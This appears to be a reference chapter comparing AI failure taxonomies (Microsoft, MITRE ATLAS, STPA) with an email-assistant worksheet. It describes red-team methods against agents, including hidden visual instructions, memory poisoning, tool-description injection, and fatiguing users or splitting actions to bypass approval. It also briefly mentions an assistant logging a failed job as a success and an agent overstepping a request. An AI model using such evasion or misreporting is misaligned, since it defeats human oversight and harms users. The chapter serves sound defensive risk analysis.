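| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Tiny text, off-screen buttons or images give the agent instructions that people do not notice | No meaningful precedent in the first version |
| Session context contamination | Data from an attacker early in a session biases later steps, but no single step triggers a safety control | Resembles memory poisoning within one session |
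| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious server hides instructions in a tool description or overrides a trusted server | Updates the entry on compromised tools |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its memory interface or the rules for when it asks for approval | Treats the leaking of prompts as more serious in agents than in chatbots |

According to Microsoft, the red team's findings confirmed some of the first version's predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. In one confirmed prediction, Bryan and colleagues (2025) described a user who receives so many requests for approval that he stops reading them and approves a malicious action. Over the next year, the red team exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure, and tiring out the user was one of its methods. It also manipulated systems that asked for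 approval probabilistically rather than by a fixed rule, and broke up harmful actions into steps too small to seem worth reviewing.

The prediction about prompt injection also proved correct, and the red team often combined the attack with memory poisoning. One successful injection could plant an instruction in the agent's memory, where it would remain in later sessions.

Visual attacks are the clearest example of something the first version missed. Capability disclosure also mattered more than one might expect, because many of the most damaging attacks depended on knowing how the system was built, and the red team could often learn this just by asking the agent. Prompt leaking was not new, since Perez and Ribeiro had measured it in 2022. But while it is mostly an embarrassment for a chatbot, it is more serious for an agent because an attacker can use the leaked prompt to work out which tools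 to target.

Microsoft does not name any prediction that proved false or announce that it removed any entry. This is unfortunate for teams that use the taxonomy, who might lower a rating or drop a row if they knew a prediction had failed in practice. The company also describes its findings with phrases such as "very high frequency" instead of numbers, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

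Microsoft collected the seven additions through red teaming, so all of them matter mainly because of attackers. A red team will find a way to trick an agent with hidden text, but it is much less likely to record an agent that misreads a tool's output without being tricked. Such misreadings were the most common decisive failure in the runs labelled by Barke and colleagues, also at Microsoft. The year of testing therefore provides a lot of evidence about the taxonomy's security half and very little about its 11 safety entries.

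### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

The 2020 matrix became ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It describes attacks in terms of tactics (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and techniques (the methods used to reach it). MITRE launched it in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

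An ATLAS technique usually belongs in the cause column of an FMEA worksheet, because it describes what an attacker does rather than how a component fails. ATLAS covers hallucination and sycophancy only when an attacker exploits them.

In November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced additions on generative AI, which it had developed with Microsoft. They drew on three cases from that year:

- A malicious website could take control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation. MITRE describes this as indirect prompt injection.
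- MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to solve mathematical problems, let an attacker reach the host system's settings and the key to its GPT-3 account.
- Researchers altered a language model to give false facts and uploaded it to a public site, where others could download it.

The next large addition for agents came in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATLAS lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, including poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. ATLAS then had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE's (2026) data file, dated 27 May, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques.

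ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and three months, and 35 more in the next eight months. MITRE had put more effort into collecting techniques, though attackers may also have become more inventive. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a joint project with companies, begun in 2024, that contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit entries, and MITRE began to publish updates every month.

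MITRE can now investigate a new framework within weeks of its release, as it did with OpenClaw. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (Sundar, 2026), ready by 9 February 2026, matched the reported incidents to ATLAS techniques and identified controls. Microsoft's revised taxonomy, which cites OpenClaw as one reason for the revision, followed about four months later. MITRE used its catalogue to explain particular incidents, while Microsoft had to decide which new failure modes deserved a permanent entry.

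Other organisations had begun listing what can go wrong with agents before Microsoft published its taxonomy in 2025. Bryan and colleagues cite the entry on overreliance in the 2023–24 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security group, to explain how an organisation can lose knowledge by delegating too much to agents. They also used OWASP's separate guide to threats from agents and an article from NIST, the US standards institute, on testing whether attackers can hijack an agent.

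### How long each failure took to get an entry

The revision lag is the time between the first published demonstration of a failure and its first listing by name in a given catalogue. The table compares Microsoft's failure-mode lists with ATLAS.

| Failure | Technical change behind it | First published demonstration | First Microsoft entry and lag | First ATLAS entry and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
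| Hallucination | Systems that write free text | 2017, in news summaries | April 2025, "Hallucinations"; over 7 years | Outside its scope without an attacker |
| Prompt injection | Models that follow instructions in their input | September 2022, on GPT-3 | April 2025, "Cross domain prompt injection"; 31 months | November 2023; 14 months |
| Sycophancy | Training on human ratings | 2022, in multiple-choice questions | None by June 2026; over 3 years so far | Outside its scope without an attacker |
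| Tool misuse | Software that carries out a model's output | 2023, in MathGPT and a ChatGPT plugin | April 2025, "Tool compromise" and "Excessive agency"; 17 to 27 months | November 2023; under 11 months |
| Multi-step error | Agents that work through many steps | 2025, in records of multi-agent runs | None by June 2026; at least 5 months so far | Outside its scope without an attacker |

Several of these dates are approximate. MITRE's 2023 announcement describes cases but does not name the new techniques, so the ATLAS dates for prompt injection and tool misuse are those of the announcement. Microsoft does not use the name "tool misuse" either, and has two entries for the failure, one for when an attacker causes it and one for when no attacker is involved. Multi-step errors could be dated much earlier, because Manheim described failures between agents in 2018, but he was writing about older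 systems such as pricing bots and partly about mathematical models.

The delays don't reflect how long researchers had known about a failure. Hallucination was demonstrated first of the five, but it had the longest delay of those that now have an entry. Prompt injection appeared five years later and entered ATLAS within 14 months. One likely reason is that security researchers already had a routine for such problems. They report an attack to the company responsible, the company fixes it if it can, and someone adds the case to a database. There is no comparable routine for cataloguing flattering replies.

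Five failures and two publishers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Scope explains some of the pattern, because MITRE's catalogue is designed to cover attacks. It explains less for Microsoft, which has included failures without an attacker since 2019.

A publisher may also have known about a failure long before listing it. Microsoft helped MITRE with the 2023 additions, which included an indirect prompt injection, and Siva Kumar commented on them for the company. Microsoft published its own list of failure modes for agents 17 months later. The 31-month lag in the table therefore reflects when Microsoft chose to publish a new list, not when its staff learned of the attack.

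Neither Microsoft nor MITRE was consistently first to catalogue agent failures. Microsoft listed memory poisoning in April 2025, and MITRE added a corresponding sub-technique to ATLAS five months later. The same ATLAS release had an entry for poisoning a conversation thread, and Microsoft added its nearest equivalent, session context contamination, nine months after that. Both of these entries require an attacker, so neither would cover the genuine alert that misled Wu's assistant.

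### What a count of entries can hide

A catalogue can grow without anyone having discovered a new failure. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for ATT&CK lists 14 tactics for company networks in October, and its *Updates* (2026) lists 15 the following April, because MITRE had split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in between. A catalogue can also widen in scope while its total stays the same. In September 2025, MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name suggests a wider scope, since an attacker can misuse a tool without compromising it.

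Totals also depend on whether they include sub-techniques, which divide a broader technique into more specific ones. Eight of the 15 ATLAS additions in September 2025 are sub-techniques. ATLAS had 112 entries at the time, or 66 excluding sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter's figure of more than 45 additions includes both techniques and sub-techniques, so it can't be compared directly with the rise from 66 to 101.

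Microsoft's second version has a similar problem because some of its entries overlap. For example, if an attacker publishes an MCP server with hidden instructions in a tool description, the attack is both an agentic supply chain compromise, because the tool comes from outside, and MCP abuse, because it uses a tool description. If Microsoft kept all 27 original entries, the taxonomy now has 34, but they do not describe 34 separate failures. This does little harm if an analyst finds the same problem twice, but it matters more when someone uses the total to argue that agents have become more dangerous.

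Some contributors also have a commercial interest in longer lists. MITRE developed its September 2025 additions with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. In a later article about its contributions to the first ATLAS update of 2026, Zenity argues that traditional threat models do not fully account for agents that call tools and run continuously. The point is reasonable, but it also gives readers a reason to buy Zenity's products. Cunningham and Dotter thank several companies, including the security firms CrowdStrike, Fortinet and AttackIQ. Microsoft also sells security products.

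The entries may still be right. Security firms see many attacks before anyone else does, and the project also included organizations more likely to buy security products than sell them, such as the banks JPMorganChase and Lloyds and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. But readers should want to know what evidence supports each entry.

Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled every technique with its maturity. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in an actual incident. EchoLeak would count as demonstrated, because Microsoft reported no exploitation. A rise in realized techniques would be much better evidence of growing danger than a rise in the total number of techniques, although it would also depend partly on how many victims report attacks.

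## Whether the old categories already covered the new failures

An attack can be "realized" in MITRE's sense and still be an old failure with a new name. Some broad categories from before 2020 arguably covered everything that language models and agents later did wrong, but recent fault studies argue that these are new kinds of failure. The early lists may also have covered only single components, not whole systems. One could also argue that hallucination and prompt injection are causes, so they don't belong in a list of failures.

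### Specification, robustness and assurance

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier taxonomy of unintentional failures, a 2018 post on DeepMind's safety blog by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. The three categories in its title are specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, groups the problems of AI safety in the same way. It defines specification as whether a system's behaviour matches the designer's intentions, robustness as whether the system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether people can easily analyse and understand it.

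The newer failures fit these categories easily. Sycophancy is a specification problem, because training rewarded approval when the developer wanted good advice. Prompt injection is a robustness problem, because a hidden instruction is an input the designer did not prepare for. Wu's assistant showed an assurance problem when it recorded a failed job as a success. The categories are also general enough that they do not need revising every time a new kind of product comes out.

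The three categories are more useful for dividing up research than for filling in an FMEA worksheet. Most failures fit more than one category. An invented court case could be a specification problem because the designer wanted true answers, a robustness problem because the question was unusual, or an assurance problem because the user could not tell that the case was false. An analyst who starts from "specification" will ask whether the assistant might do something its designer did not intend. FMEA already starts with much the same question, so the category adds little, and it does not help the analyst identify effects or controls.

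### The confused deputy

Computer security had a more specific precedent. Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

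The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy explains that simple checks would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare tried letting programs switch between two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

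Hardy's solution is a capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to change the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

An email assistant that obeys a hidden instruction is in a similar position, because it acts on a stranger's request with its owner's permission. An analyst who had read Hardy would probably ask whose authority the assistant uses when it reads a stranger's email. The analyst could then work out that the stranger can damage something they could not reach directly, and that the control is to limit what the assistant can do while it reads that email. Microsoft acknowledges the precedent for one of its 2026 additions, inter-agent trust escalation, but notes that the confusion now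 comes from ordinary language rather than system calls.

In the compiler, programmers could assign one capability to the statistics and another to the debugging output. A language model, however, chooses its actions based on a single sequence of text that includes the stranger's words. If it holds one capability for the owner's files and another for sending email, an instruction hidden in those words can lead it to use both. The software around the model therefore has to decide which capabilities the model has at each step.

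Hardy's essay is strong evidence that prompt injection had a close precedent, but it would not help an analyst anticipate that a language model might invent a contract clause or flatter a user.

### Evidence for new kinds of failure

According to Shah and colleagues, agents introduce faults that are "difficult to characterize using existing taxonomies". They argue that traditional software typically fails because of faulty code, and chatbots because of hallucinations. Agents can also fail because of how the software coordinates their steps, what they have stored about the task, or what their environment returns. Shah and colleagues see the most common root causes, mismatched data formats and changed libraries, as a clash between a model's variable output and software that accepts only exact formats. This describes a malformed tool call well, but a changed library breaks an agent in much the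 same way as any other program.

The study did not test whether older taxonomies would have worked, because the team did not try to sort its 385 faults into one and count those that did not fit. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said the new taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered, and the average relevance rating was 3.97 out of 5. These results support the new taxonomy, but developers might have said something similar about an older one.

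Two annotators also found it hard to decide what counted as an agent project. When they first sorted GitHub projects independently, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.32. It rose to 0.83 in a second round, after they refined the criteria. If the boundary of the category is this unclear, the claim that agents fail in fundamentally different ways needs more support.

In *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025), Mu, Wang and colleagues make a similar claim about the software used to build and run language models. They examined problem reports from three major frameworks and eight related toolkits, then interviewed 11 users and eight framework developers. They write that language models expose "novel bug patterns rarely observed in smaller models", and that researchers therefore need to rethink how they classify defects. But their interviewees often met memory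 overflows, numerical errors and failures in training across many machines. Most of these sound like familiar failures that larger models make more common. In an FMEA, a failure that becomes more common needs a higher occurrence rating in its existing row.

Whether a failure counts as new also depends on what it is compared with. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) compares agents with other generative AI, so hallucination counts as an existing failure. It would have been much more likely to count as new in a comparison with the classifiers that dominated the 2019 list.

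The best reason to treat a failure as new is that the old control does not work. In their 2019 entry on supply-chain attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues mention 22 shared models that had no checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. A checksum would also show that someone had altered an agent's tool description after publication, but it would not detect a harmful instruction that the original publisher had put there. Microsoft's 2026 recommendations therefore keep the older kind of check and add a scan for hidden instructions.

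### Lists of components

Microsoft describes the 2019 list as covering "traditional AI systems", which comes close to saying that the early lists had a narrower subject. A comparison with hardware makes this view attractive, since nobody would call a list of capacitor failures incomplete for leaving out the ways a whole radio can fail.

Some of the newer failures do require a larger system. According to Microsoft's 2026 revision, tests of the model alone will not reveal trust escalation between agents, session contamination, or attacks that bypass human approval without a click. The Gradient Institute's guidance for organisations that control all the agents in a system lists six main failure modes. One that requires multiple agents is a cascading reliability failure, in which errors spread through the network and agents reinforce them. Another is monoculture collapse, in which agents built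 on similar models share the same weaknesses.

Hardy's compiler also fits this view. The code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. Someone reviewing only the code would have found nothing wrong.

However, the 2019 list covers more than component failures. It has entries on robots that damage their surroundings, bugs in supporting software and the lack of realistic tests. A limited scope also cannot explain why the list omits hallucination and sycophancy, because a language model can invent a court case or praise a bad plan without tools, memory or other agents.

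### Causes, events and impacts

In *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, Politano (2026) objects to listing prompt injection and hallucination as risks in a risk register, the inventory that banks and other companies use to track what could go wrong. He separates the cause, such as a prompt injection, from the event (an unauthorised payment) and the impact (a financial loss). An event can have several causes, but each incident gets only one main event, so that the company does not count it twice.

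In one of his examples, someone exploits weak identity checks to get a large refund from a customer-service agent. The weak check is the cause, external fraud is the event, and the lost money is the impact. Separating these is useful in practice because requiring approval for large refunds works whether the agent was tricked by a false identity, followed a hidden instruction or misunderstood its task. The company can also add up its losses from unauthorised refunds without first settling why each one happened.

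However, his scheme does not fully separate causes from events. He calls an event "Unauthorized Execution" if an attacker redirected the agent, and "Autonomous Policy Violation" if the agent exceeded its limits without outside manipulation. The same payment could be either, so an investigator who does not yet know whether there was an attacker cannot choose between them.

Politano's argument and the worksheet can both be right because they apply at different levels. A bank treats an unauthorised payment as the event and the agent's obeying a hidden instruction as its cause, while the team that builds the agent treats obeying the instruction as the failure mode and the payment as its effect. The team also needs more detail to choose its controls. An approval step can stop an unwanted payment whatever its cause. But a false statement about a contract may come from an invented clause or a badly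 scanned page, and each needs a different check.

Describing failures by their results also makes them look older. Companies were sending unauthorised payments and losing files long before language models existed. Someone who sorts failures this way will find few new ones and have less guidance on how to prevent them.

### A worksheet for an email assistant

The coverage test can make this dispute more concrete. The table below lists ten illustrative failures of an assistant that reads, searches, drafts, sends and deletes email for an employee, and keeps notes for later. It leaves out causes and ratings because the test does not use them.

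| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Control that should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Quotes a contract clause that does not exist | The user relies on it in a dispute | Software looks up the quotation in the contract |
| Read | Obeys a hidden instruction to forward a contract | A stranger learns confidential terms | No access to files or sending while it processes outside email |
| Draft | Endorses the user's plan to stop paying a supplier | The user breaks the contract | Tests with bad plans, and training that rewards correction |
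| Delete | Deletes the wrong folder | The user loses client emails | A preview and a way to restore deleted folders |
| Send | Sends an email when the user wanted only a draft | A client acts on an offer nobody approved | The user approves the recipient and the text |
| Search | Picks an outdated contract, then bases every later step on it | The final reply is wrong although the later steps look correct | A fresh check of the source before the reply goes out |
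| Send | Resends an email in a loop because no confirmation arrives | A client gets hundreds of copies | A limit of one delivery for each draft |
| Read | Saves a note that a client accepted a price, when the client only asked about it | Drafts in later weeks use the wrong price | Someone checks the note against the email before it is saved |
| Read | Misreads an amount on a blurry scan | The user pays too much | Tests on blurry scans, and a warning when quality is poor |
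| Send | Reveals a person's details from its training data to an outsider who keeps asking | The person loses privacy | Removal of personal details before training |

"Yes" (Y) means that the entry's definition, example or recommended controls would probably give the analyst what the question asks for, and "no" (N) means that they probably would not. An answer is doubtful (?) if the analyst would have to take a further step that the entry does not suggest, such as recognising that a failure can happen without the attacker the entry describes. An entry covers a failure only if it gets three yeses.

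The analyst uses the 2019 list without Microsoft's separate threat model. The 2026 scores use Bryan and colleagues' wording of the original 27 entries, plus the seven additions and the new controls. Each score shows, in order, whether the analyst would write the failure down, state its effects and choose a control that works.

| Failure | Closest 2019 entry | 2019 score | Closest 2026 entry | 2026 score |
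|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clause | Natural adversarial examples | ? ? N | Hallucinations | Y Y N |
| Hidden instruction | Reprogramming | ? N N | Cross-domain prompt injection | Y Y Y |
| Bad plan endorsed | Reward hacking | ? N ? | Bias amplification | ? ? N |
| Wrong folder deleted | Side effects | Y Y N | Misinterpretation of instructions | Y Y Y |
| Unrequested email | Side effects | ? ? N | Excessive agency | Y Y Y |
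| Early error carried forward | Incomplete testing | ? ? ? | Session context contamination | ? Y N |
| Resend loop | None | N N N | Resource exhaustion | ? N ? |
| False note in memory | Poisoning | ? Y N | Memory poisoning | ? Y Y |
| Misread scan | Common corruption | Y Y Y | Hallucinations | ? ? N |
| Leaked training data | Model inversion and membership inference | Y Y ? | None | N N N |

The scoring is this reference's own, and some of the answers need explaining.

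The 2026 taxonomy covers unwanted actions well because its scenarios resemble those in the worksheet. In one, listed under excessive agency, a manager asks an agent for advice about an employee and the agent dismisses the employee. In another, a user approves an email without seeing its recipient or contents. In its revised controls, Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and a summary based on the actual tool call instead of the agent's own description. These controls would help with both the unrequested email and the wrong folder. If the agent describes the folder as old drafts but the summary shows a client folder, the user has a chance to notice the mismatch.

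The two memory scores show that an entry can fit a failure badly and still suggest a good control. Memory poisoning requires an attacker, and no attacker was behind the false note about the price. But Bryan and colleagues recommend outside approval for memory updates, which would also catch an honest mistake if the person checking compares the note with the email. The 2019 entry on poisoning suggests filtering hostile messages, which would not help here because the client's message was not hostile.

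The 2026 scenario closest to the resend loop has an attacker make an agent call a reviewer 100,000 times and use up the system's capacity. An analyst might think of a loop without an attacker, but would probably list its effect as high costs, not a client's full inbox. A limit on calls should help, but the right limit depends on the effect, because a cap of 1,000 calls might protect the budget and still let a client receive 1,000 emails.

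An analyst who reads the 2026 entry on hallucinations would think of the invented clause, but none of the recommended controls compares an answer with its source. The entry defines a hallucination as incorrect information that the agent presents as fact, which also covers a misread amount. But its example is a melting point that the agent gets wrong when answering from its own knowledge, so few analysts would think of blurry scans.

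The 2026 catalogue has no entry for leaked training data because Bryan and colleagues left out most failures that agents inherit from their models. The 2019 catalogue has two entries that cover it well, but both describe attackers who learn private facts through careful queries, which may lead a team to limit queries and leave the data in the model.

### How the doubtful answers change the result

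Twenty of the 60 answers are doubtful. The table first counts them as no, then as yes.

| Number of failures out of ten | 2019 list, doubtful as no | 2019 list, doubtful as yes | 2026 taxonomy, doubtful as no | 2026 taxonomy, doubtful as yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst writes it down | 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Analyst states the effects | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Analyst chooses a working control | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
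| All three | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first row explains much of the disagreement about whether the failures were new. A generous reader can match nine of the ten to an entry in the 2019 list, while a strict reader can match only three. The generous reading has some basis, since Microsoft tells users of its taxonomy to ask whether each entry could occur in their own system and under what conditions. An analyst who asks this will find more failures than one who only checks definitions.

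The lists differ more clearly in the controls they lead to. Even on the generous reading, the 2019 list leads to a working control for only four failures, while the 2026 taxonomy does so for the same number on the strict reading. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Siva Kumar and colleagues, who chose not to recommend remedies, but the controls in Microsoft's threat model would not have stopped the hidden instruction either.

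The 2019 list and the 2026 taxonomy could tie at three failures each if every doubtful answer for the list became yes and every one for the taxonomy became no. The 2019 list would then cover the misread scan, the leaked training data and the early error, while the 2026 taxonomy would cover the hidden instruction, the deleted folder and the unrequested email. A team that replaced the old list with the new one could therefore lose coverage of some failures. A team that used both would cover four failures on the strict reading and seven on the generous one, but the invented clause, the bad plan and the resend loop would still be uncovered.

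These results only partly support the component view. The invented clause, the bad plan, the misread scan and the leaked data can all occur without tools, stored notes or a long series of steps. The 2019 list covers the misread scan and may cover the leaked data, but it doesn't cover the invented clause or the bad plan. The better explanation for those two omissions is that the list's examples came mostly from systems that did not write free text.

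Older sources outside machine learning would have filled some of the gaps. Hardy's essay covers the hidden instruction. The US Department of Defense's 1980 checklist includes the question of what happens if a component does not stop when it should, and an analyst who applied that question to sending email would probably find the resend loop. With both sources, an analyst in 2020 could have covered three failures on the strict reading instead of one. But the right sources are easier to pick once the failures are known. The 1980 standard excluded software, and an engineer working on an email assistant had no particular reason to read Hardy's essay, which is about a compiler at Tymshare.

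The counts also depend on which failures were chosen. Eight of the ten are kinds that became prominent after 2019, and a worksheet with five classifier errors would have favoured the older list. Hindsight also affects the scores. A fairer experiment would give each list to engineers who had never seen these failures and compare their worksheets, but such engineers would be hard to find by 2026 because hallucinations, for example, are so widely known.

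## How long a catalogue stays usable and when to reopen it

Several teams tested their lists before publishing them, and the lists did well. Some teams asked developers whether they had met the listed faults. Others ran a saturation check, in which they sorted more cases until no new categories appeared. Both tests compare a list with the systems in use at the time, so neither showed that a different kind of system would make the list incomplete.

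### What surveys and saturation checks measure

Humbatova and colleagues used both tests for their 2019 taxonomy. They sorted their online material in six rounds and stopped after the sixth because it added no new intermediate category. But that round still added 13 new fault types from only 48 relevant items, and the interviews then added another 27. The list of specific types, which an analyst needs to fill in a worksheet, was therefore still growing when the sorting stopped.

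In their survey, 13 of the 15 categories were familiar to at least half of the 21 developers. The team also asked for faults the questionnaire had left out, and developers gave seven examples. Three were ordinary programming mistakes, three fitted an existing category, and one described an effect instead of a cause, so the team added nothing to the catalogue. A developer who reported that a translation system had invented a sentence would probably have been describing an effect too.

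Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter check in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*. They collected 929 bugs, reported up to 1 December 2024, from five inference engines, the software that runs trained language models. They built their categories from a random half, and two people then independently sorted the other 464. The two were unsure about 0.9% of cases, but these all turned out to fit existing categories, so the team added none.

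If a share q of all bugs belonged to a missing category, the chance that none of them appeared among 464 random bugs would be (1 − q)⁴⁶⁴, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.64%. The list therefore probably missed fewer than one bug in 150, assuming nobody forced odd cases into a broad category. But this estimate holds only for those engines in that period, because a random split puts old and new bugs in both halves. To find out how long a list stays usable, a team would have to build it from older cases and test it on newer ones, roughly as Li, Bahsoon and Chen did with later papers on agents.

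The 83.8% coverage that developers reported for the taxonomy by Shah and colleagues has the same limit, because the team built it from projects active in June 2025. OpenClaw, one of Microsoft's reasons for revising its own list, came out seven months later. The developers also wanted more on coordination between agents and on observability (how well people can see what an agent is doing), and these suggestions may be a better guide to the future than the percentage.

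*DriveSafe* (2026), a list of 129 risks for driving assistants built on language models, acknowledges that new risks may emerge as driving environments and users' behaviour change. This caution is fair, but a team can't use it to decide when to review the list.

### Three changes that age a list

The five newer failures became important after changes in what models output, how developers train them, and what they connect to.

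| Change | Earlier systems | Later systems | Failures that became important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A label from a fixed set | Any text | Hallucination |
| Training | Mostly examples with known answers | Also training to follow instructions and earn high ratings from people | Prompt injection, sycophancy |
| Connections | Other software reads the label | The model reads outside text, uses tools and works with other agents | Tool misuse, multi-step error |

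The division is not exact. Prompt injection depends on training, because models learn to follow instructions, but it did little damage when its only result was a sentence in the wrong language. It became dangerous once assistants could read strangers' emails and open company files. A change can therefore create a new failure mode, which needs a new row in the worksheet, or make an old one worse, which calls for a higher severity rating in the existing row.

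Microsoft gave four reasons for its 2026 revision. Three are new connections, and the fourth is new evidence about existing systems from a year of test attacks. A catalogue can therefore become outdated even if the technology does not change.

Microsoft expects more failure modes from large-scale long-term memory, agents that create other agents, and agents that act in the physical world. All three also change what a model is connected to, which is an understandable focus for a team that attacks finished systems. A company that watched only for such changes would have missed the new reward signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025, because that signal changed only the model's training.

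### Review dates and review triggers

The simplest policy is to review the list on a fixed date, perhaps once a year. This is easy to plan and for an auditor to check, but it can be very slow. If a change is equally likely at any time of year, a team that reviews annually will wait six months on average before considering it. According to Microsoft, OpenClaw's release led to more than 2,100 new agents within 48 hours, and over 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and passwords within the first week.

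The alternative is to reopen the list after certain kinds of change, such as a new model, training signal or tool. FMEA practice already works partly this way, since car makers return to their baseline worksheet for each new product.

Rules for AI also use triggers. The European Union's Code of Practice sets duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a provider that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the risk identification. A new safeguard is a sensible trigger because safeguards have their own failure modes. An approval step, for instance, fails when a tired user approves everything. But a company that only connects a model it bought to its email would not have this duty.

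*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most risk-management standards include monitoring and review, but that the two main AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mostly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. A team that follows these two standards still has to decide which changes to a language model or agent should reopen its failure catalogue.

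*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a typical AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, and describes two situations that call for different policies. In one, the company upgrades the agent's model, and the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring software is still tuned to the old model. An upgrade like this is an obvious trigger for reopening the catalogue, because the old detection ratings may be wrong even if the new model has no new failure mode.

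The other situation is gradual. Over several months, staff grant more exceptions to the permission rules and delete monitoring rules that never caught anything. The amount of code to review grows, but the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at the same time. No single event would trigger a review, so the company also needs a fixed review date. It could also set limits on figures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, and reopen the list when any figure exceeds its limit.

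Both situations are plausible but unobserved, because the team had only public documents and no operating data. Triggers work only if someone notices the change, so a customer who cannot see how a supplier trains its model should treat every new version as a trigger. Even a team that notices a trigger may not test for the resulting failure. OpenAI knew about its new reward signal but had no release test for sycophancy.

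### Four unsafe ways to send an email

One proposal is to derive possible failures from a description of the system, so that it matters less whether the catalogue is current. Analysts can do this with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which they use to look for unsafe commands, even when no part has broken. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe and what might cause that.

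*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four possibilities to consider for every command. The table gives illustrative examples of each for the "send mail" command, using the email assistant from the earlier worksheet.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant does not give it | A notice to end a contract never goes out, and the contract renews |
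| The assistant gives it and causes harm | A stranger receives a contract, or a client receives an offer nobody approved |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant sends a price before checking that the contract is current |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The assistant resends one message hundreds of times, or stops halfway through a list of recipients |

Tool misuse is easy to find with this method. An analyst needs to understand email, but not language models, to write any of these rows. The rows include the resend loop, which neither the 2019 list nor the 2026 taxonomy fully covered.

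It finds only some multi-step errors. The question about order can reveal that the assistant might send a price before checking the contract. The later search for causes can lead the analyst to ask what wrong information the assistant might have had. But an analyst who examines only the last command could easily miss a mistake made 20 steps earlier.

An analyst using this method would find the effect of prompt injection but might miss the cause. The analyst would write down that a stranger might receive a contract, and would probably blame a mistyped address. Only someone who knows that a model can obey text in an incoming email would think of an attacker. An analyst who didn't know this would set the occurrence rating too low, because an attacker can keep trying. A rule that blocks confidential files from leaving the company would help whatever the cause.

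Hallucination is harder to handle. An analyst who considers an email's content as well as its recipient will note that it might contain a false statement. The natural control is to have the user read each email before it goes out, but the user may well believe an invented contract clause. An analyst who knows that models invent quotations is more likely to have software look up the clause in the contract.

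An analyst who starts from the command "send mail" will not find sycophancy, because the assistant praises the user's bad plan before anyone sends anything. The analyst would need to add "give advice" as another command, and even then "gives harmful advice" covers every kind of bad advice. To test for sycophancy, the analyst has to suspect that the advice depends on what the user wants to hear, then ask the same question with different user opinions included.

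### Results with language-model systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, with no attacker involved, reveals the reason for the appointment in an email to colleagues.

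The team started from what each person affected would value. The user wants privacy and the colleagues want prompt notice, so the team wrote two rules. An email must not contain anything private to anyone but its recipient, and the agent must send each attendee one email immediately after every change. The second rule covers a command the agent fails to give, which a team thinking only about leaks could easily miss.

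Doshi and colleagues then wrote a formal model of the tools and rules and had a program search it for violations. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences of tool calls that leaked private data. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none within the limited length it searched, and the modelled agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a promising result for a control that doesn't depend on knowing why the language model misbehaves. However, they tested only a formal model of the system and had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The rules also work only if private data is labelled correctly.

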